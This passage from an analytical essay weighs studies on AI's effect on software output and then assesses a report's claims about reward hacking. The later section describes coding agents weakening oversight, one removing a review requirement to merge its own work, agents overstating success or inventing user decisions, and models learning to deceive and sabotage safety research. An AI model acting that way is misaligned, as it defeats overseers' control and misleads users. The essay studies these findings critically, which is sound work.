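He et al. also checked whether developers had to fix their own AI-written code soon afterwards. Within seven days of merging a pull request labelled as AI-written, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so people who used AI were mostly busier. The adjusted difference between the two effects was 0.3 points, with a p-value of 0.78, which implies a 95% interval from about −1.8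 to 2.4 points. This interval excludes a large rise in quick self-corrections, but the check did not count fixes by colleagues.

He and colleagues conclude that they found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out some loss of quality. The evidence supports that conclusion but not the stronger claim that doubling output did no harm.

AI adoption at this company raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. If adoption also did hidden damage by making the new code hard to maintain, the advantage of the newer repositories should shrink as they age. Better AI models could hide this effect by making bad code easier to work with, so a cleaner test would have the same developers, using the same tools, extend code from 2024 and code from 2026.

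### From commits to downloads

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Nobody set these developers a common target, so this is not a study of gaming. It is useful here because it measures software production at several distances from what users want:

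| Measure | Change | What the measure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17 times as many | Little, since AI tools can write longer code for the same job |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +180% | The increase was not only in wordiness |
| Projects worked on | +50% | Developers spread their work over more projects |
| Releases | +30% | Developers packaged and published more versions |
| New apps in stores | Up sharply on Apple's store, less on others | Some of the extra software reached the public |
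| Use of new apps in their first three months | No rise | The extra apps did not attract a large new audience |

The first four figures are estimated effects of adopting all the generations of AI tools in the study. They are unlikely to reflect only bursts of enthusiasm, because developers who adopted two non-AI tools had a lasting rise in commits of at most about 23%. The app-store figures are weaker evidence about AI, because they are trends over time with no comparison group.

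Commits rose by 180% but releases rose by only 30%, so someone who saw only the commits would have greatly overestimated the gain. The gap between the two measures does not mean that anyone was worse off, though someone who saw only the gap might have mistaken a modest gain for a loss.

The gap also has more than one possible cause. Demirer and colleagues argue that people still have to review, combine and publish the code, and that these steps hold back the rest of the process. A model of production in which AI output is a poor substitute for human effort reproduces the pattern well. But the percentages could also shrink like this if much of the extra code was not worth releasing. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, names human bottlenecks as the cause. Demirer and colleagues are more cautious about why use of new apps stayed flat,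 and say they cannot tell from their data whether the apps are low quality or people need time to discover them.

Measuring use rules out some optimistic accounts. If the additional apps had included major hits, or if thousands of niche apps had each found new users, total use should have risen. Demirer and colleagues also argue that users are not getting better-matched apps, because a growing share of new apps finds almost no audience. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

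This last inference is doubtful because it relies on the share of apps with at least ten ratings rather than the number. The share fell from 21% to 14%, so the number fell only if the total grew by less than half. New apps on Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. More apps than before may therefore be finding a small audience, as we would expect if some users were switching to apps that suit them better.

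Downloads are still a proxy. They leave out software that firms write for themselves, improvements to existing apps, and how much each app is worth to its users. Testers could compare random samples of apps from 2024 and 2026 without knowing the dates, which would help separate poor quality from slow discovery. To establish harm, researchers would need evidence that users lost something, for example because useless apps made good ones harder to find.

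### Three statements in MIRI's report

Rogero uses the term "reward hacking" for roughly what is here called gaming. Rogero claims that training reinforces successful cheating, and calls this "almost tautologically true". The claim holds because training on a score makes whatever behaviour raised the score more likely, including any cheating that did so. This argument makes no claim about the target, so it does not require measuring it. Rogero adds some evidence, including an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model increasingly favoured the grader over human instructions as training progressed.

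Rogero also states that cheating is not limited to tests. A few clear cases from ordinary use are enough to support this claim, and *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research organisation Transluce, provides them. Transluce had an AI model judge 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In one case, an agent removed a project's review requirement, merged its own unreviewed work and then restored the requirement. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions included a severe case of weakening oversight, and 1.8% included a severe case of overstating success.

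Those percentages are not rates of harm, because a case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. One agent invented a dozen product decisions and recorded them as the user's own. Transluce counted this as severe because it was flagrant, although the user objected and the record was removed from a side branch of the project. Rogero's wording, "flagrant or highly consequential", preserves the distinction, but a reader who remembers only "severe" could easily miss it.

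*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring consequences. It reports 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, found in 20,574 sessions partly from the same public data. In about 90.5% of these episodes the developer lost only effort or trust, 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. An AI model assigned these labels, and its severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of a sample.

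This study also cannot count failures that nobody noticed or that developers quietly fixed. Tang and colleagues therefore warn against treating the result as evidence that agents are inherently safe. They also report that the rate of visible failures per user message declined over time. That could mean agents improved, but the rate would also decline if developers checked less of the agents' work.

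Rogero comes closest to a claim about harm in stating that learning to reward hack made a model much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. The statement is based on an experiment at Anthropic, which provides the right kind of evidence because the researchers measured behaviour that the training score did not record and compared it with the model's behaviour before it learned to hack. The experiment supports the claim that gaming a score can damage a hidden dimension of a model's conduct, but not the claim that gaming always causes the same damage.

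The same research shows how much the consequences can vary. Developers can reduce the spread of bad behaviour by telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model may still exploit the score, but it is less likely to become deceptive elsewhere. Rogero cautions that why this works is not well understood and that later work found gaps in the protection.

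Rogero reports mixed results on whether more capable models hack more often. In *SpecBench*, one of the studies behind that conclusion, the gap between visible and held-out test results reflects both hacking and weaker models' inability to do some of the work. Even a clear trend in how often models hack would not establish that more optimisation does more harm, because hacks can differ in how much damage they do.
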